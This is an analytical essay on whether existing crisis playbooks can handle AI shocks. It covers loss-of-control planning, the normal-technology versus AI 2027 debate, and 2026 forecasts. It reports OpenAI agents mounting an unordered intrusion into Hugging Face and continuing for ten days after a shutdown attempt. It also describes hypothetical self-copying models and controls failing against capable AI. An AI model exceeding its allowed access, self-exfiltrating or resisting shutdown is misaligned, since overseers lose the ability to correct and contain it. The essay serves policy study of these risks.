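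The team also compared several ways of setting priorities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost all of them. But when the team counted only measures that could stop the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing AI systems already in use. The most general lessons from past crises, such as clear command and good communication, help almost everywhere but rarely stop the harm by themselves.

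These results are preliminary. The researchers rated the 13 capabilities themselves, each at most twice, and say they do not hold the results strongly. The "deployable" rating assumed a generally competent government, but governments vary in competence. The scenarios also differed about as much within a class as between classes, so a planner may not learn much about what a crisis will require from knowing that it is a "cyber" one.

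The pilot can't settle what "most" means, because the team chose scenarios for their variety and severity and ignored how often they would happen. The 62 per cent describes a set of ratings, not the share of future AI shocks that playbooks will fit. Even the lowest level on the team's severity scale was a national or systemic crisis, so a fraud like the one on Arup would not qualify, however common such frauds became. The pilot didn't estimate losses either. Its evidence suggests, more narrowly, that existing institutions would help more in a severe cyber crisis than in a severe loss of control.

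### Whether people can afford to learn by doing

Most of the playbooks in the seven cases came from earlier failures. For example, regulators introduced trading halts after the 1987 crash and improved them after 2010. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, doubts that people can prepare for AI by learning from failures as they happen. Organisations in nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and cybersecurity learned to work together over decades. With AI, the possible harm is growing while the time to respond is shrinking, which Mengesha thinks makes learning by doing "undesirable or infeasible".

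Organisations also lack shared terms for AI incidents. Nuclear agencies have a standard scale for rating accidents, so people in different organisations need not argue about terms during an emergency. No similar scale covers a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but then fails to improve itself, so responders might spend the first hours deciding whether they had an emergency.

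Mengesha still draws on the older fields. The paper proposes a register in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for a set of scenarios. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and regular tabletop exercises would test them. This would bring advance commitments and shared procedures from the older fields to AI without first going through the kind of disasters that produced them. Mengesha admits that some organisations might file impressive plans that they could not carry out.

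Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, reply that small failures will usually come first. They argue that an AI system will have to prove reliable in less critical work long before anyone lets it make important decisions. A system that badly misunderstands instructions would fail at that earlier work, and people would learn from the failures.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the least cautious adopters set the pace. One example is an untested update to Grok, after which the chatbot publicly called itself "MechaHitler". Another is a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals. The group hopes for many chances to learn from mistakes but wants to prepare for having "exactly one chance" at the biggest risk.

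The Hugging Face intrusion gives some support to each side. The damage was modest and both companies learned a great deal, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect learning to happen. But OpenAI's agents took access to Hugging Face that nobody had trusted them with, so a rule that systems must earn trust gradually would not have stopped them. Learning from small failures also requires people to act on them, and OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding a serious compromise.

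### A separate plan for loss of control

In October 2025 four RAND researchers, Boudreaux, Vermeer, Horton and Kalra, argued for planning specifically for loss of control. An example from Mengesha and colleagues shows why a general cyber plan might not be enough. In the example, an unreleased model copies itself onto cloud computers it has rented. Someone has to notice, and one agency has to take charge. Officials then need the legal power to make the cloud company give them access and shut the model down. In many countries nobody clearly holds that power, so the playbook for this case would be new.

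RAND also rehearsed such a crisis in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, in which participants played the senior officials on the US National Security Council's main crisis committee and had to recommend a response. The threat was new, but even this exercise started from an existing institution, a committee that has dealt with many other emergencies.

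Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) also borrowed heavily from other fields in their work on loss of control. They drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning because people in those fields prepare for threats without knowing exactly what will happen or when. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree. If this is right, milder incidents could give existing responders some practice before a severe one, though the severe one could come first.

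Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on many kinds of control between sealing an AI system off completely and having a person approve everything it does. Auditors can test a system before and during use, and monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. Somani and colleagues recommend similar measures, including better protection for model weights and a stronger safety culture at AI companies. Planners could also tie a separate plan too closely to one scenario, as Britain did with influenza.

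The AI Futures Project accepts that control is important while AI is close to human ability, but expects it to fail against much more capable systems. Ordinary cybersecurity assumes that defenders know which of their own tools they can trust and that attackers have limited resources. Spy agencies can't assume either, so they also worry about whether their own agents are loyal. A company that used AI to guard against AI might one day be in the same position, and its defence would fail if both systems were working against it.

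Nothing like that happened at Hugging Face, where the downloaded model did what the investigators asked. But the possibility is a good reason to check an AI tool's findings against evidence the tool did not produce. In their joint article in Asterisk, the two camps agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not rely on alignment as the only defence. They disagree about strong AGI, because the AI 2027 team expects other controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

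### Harm that nobody can undo

Customers got their services back after the CrowdStrike outage and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. But recovery could not undo the deaths from COVID-19, and nobody can reliably recall a stolen model's weights once the thief has copied them. Limiting irreversible harm like this depends almost entirely on prevention and early containment.

Critics can use the earlier example to show why this matters even if such a disaster is unlikely. Suppose the 99 smaller shocks are certain and the $10 billion one is only possible. The $10 billion shock makes up more than half of expected losses if its probability is above 9.9 per cent. For a $1 trillion shock, the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent. A disaster that killed most of humanity would have no sensible dollar value.

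Narayanan and Kapoor reject this reasoning because they think nobody can estimate such probabilities for AI. In their original essay, passages of which the AI Futures Project quotes, they call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the matter. They don't regard nuclear war as speculative, because further observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

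The AI Futures Project replies that the distinction does not work, arguing mainly that great uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if the danger were absent. Forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely, and on the forecasting site Metaculus the middle half of estimates for one before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. The group also recalls that at the start of March 2020 some people considered a COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to worry about because nobody had proved that the virus would spread as easily outside China.

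That point is convincing, and Britain's failure to plan for a new disease that spread further than SARS is a good example. But a government can't work out from it how much to spend or what to spend it on. If an AI system could defeat every defence, a better response plan would do little good, and the money should go towards preventing anyone from building such a system. Irreversible harm is therefore a stronger argument for prevention than for a different response plan.

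The camps also disagree about prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation makes society less resilient. The AI Futures Project answers that governments can sometimes respond faster when there are fewer actors to deal with. It suggests that a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The fall in bitcoin supports this, since no authority could pause trading everywhere. Hugging Face's experience supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the investigators needed a model that anyone could download. The AI Futures Project adds that it does not want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone, and that it mainly has in mind rules for companies and treaties between countries.

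Some irreversible harm may have no starting point. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux warns that people could gradually hand their decisions to AI, with no "clear, dramatic moment" when they lose control. It might simply feel convenient. A playbook that starts with an alarm would be useless here. Defenders of the transfer claim can fairly say that it covers only sudden events, but then it could be true of AI shocks and still not apply to a serious AI danger.

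### Normal until strong AGI

In November 2025 the two camps agreed in Asterisk that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if anyone built and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that in that case their view would have failed or stopped being useful. This condition seemed to make the playbook claim safer.

They did not expect that world to arrive soon. They thought a company couldn't produce strong AGI just by training larger models in a laboratory, because the system would also need to learn from experience in the real world. That takes time, much as self-driving cars took over two decades to develop. The AI Futures Project objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It concludes that the delay depends on how efficiently a system learns from data, and sees no reason why AI should stop improving at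 the human level.

Both camps also expected AI before strong AGI to be mostly a tool, unable to work on its own for long periods. They expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would not be able to discover new science independently. They also thought strong AGI would probably not have arrived by then, though the AI 2027 team held this view "only barely", with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its three contributors.

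Events in 2026 made two parts of this picture out of date. OpenAI's agents worked for days on an attack that nobody had ordered, adapting when they lost one route and sharing what they found. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The cryptographic weaknesses followed within weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities nobody considered in advance, and that any fixed list of what it will do is a bad premise.

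Neither development means that strong AGI has arrived. The joint Asterisk article also predicted that AI would combine impressive test results with failures at ordinary tasks, and that still seems right. Mowshowitz found OpenAI's newest model more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. Even so, the absence of strong AGI has turned out to be a poor guide to which AI shocks will be familiar. The article's main text has held up less well than a footnote in which the AI 2027 team said that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

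### The forecasts of November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI 2027 team all forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company that reached this point would rather keep its automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The team also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a level close to the joint article's definition of strong AGI.

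Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate from METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had estimated less than a 4 per cent chance of this happening by November.

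The forecast deserves attention but is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, accepted that their modelling might contain errors, and could not say with confidence why their earlier model was wrong. Their simpler methods mostly extend recent trends and give dates for the superhuman researcher from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

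The group has also changed its forecasts often. During 2025, it moved its dates for strong AGI further into the future. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in AI 2027, a figure they later raised to roughly 75 per cent. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved some dates earlier because AI coding agents had improved faster than expected. Forecasts that move by years within twelve months are a weak basis for planning around one date, and a government can't safely assume that it has ten years either.

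Supporters of the normal-technology view still attach a condition to it but have not adopted these dates. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a July conference that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it", because he thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

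In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation on 10 November, the same day as the new forecasts. It will study self-improving AI, the spread of AI, and the bottlenecks between new abilities and their effects. They called resilience the most neglected defence and said existing institutions need serious reform. Even they do not claim that today's institutions are ready, so their view is more cautious than the simplest version of the playbook claim.

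### What the new forecasts leave standing

Parts of the argument still hold because they don't depend on how capable AI is. The historian's talk *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, which the newsletter How to Think About Technology published in November 2026, describes people adopting generative AI in an entirely ordinary way. If that is right, hospitals and power companies may still have time to preserve manual fallbacks before they come to depend on AI. Slow adoption would limit how many essential services failed when the AI did, though it would not stop an attacker or an escaped agent.

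The argument about effects also still holds. More capable AI could make steps such as patching software and replacing stolen credentials too slow or too small, but they would still be the right steps. A hospital that has lost its computers will need paper records however intelligent the attacker is.

Planners therefore learn less from the date of strong AGI than from the features of the system involved. Existing playbooks are a reasonable starting point if people can find the system, stop it and repair the damage. They become much less reliable when any one of these is impossible, which could happen before strong AGI and, for many systems, might never happen.

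Mengesha and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on signposts that would make a government revisit its plans. One could be an AI company reporting that AI now does most of its research. Another could be a group of agents that keeps working for more than a day after its developer tries to shut it down. OpenAI needed ten days to do this in July, so the second signpost would already have triggered a review.
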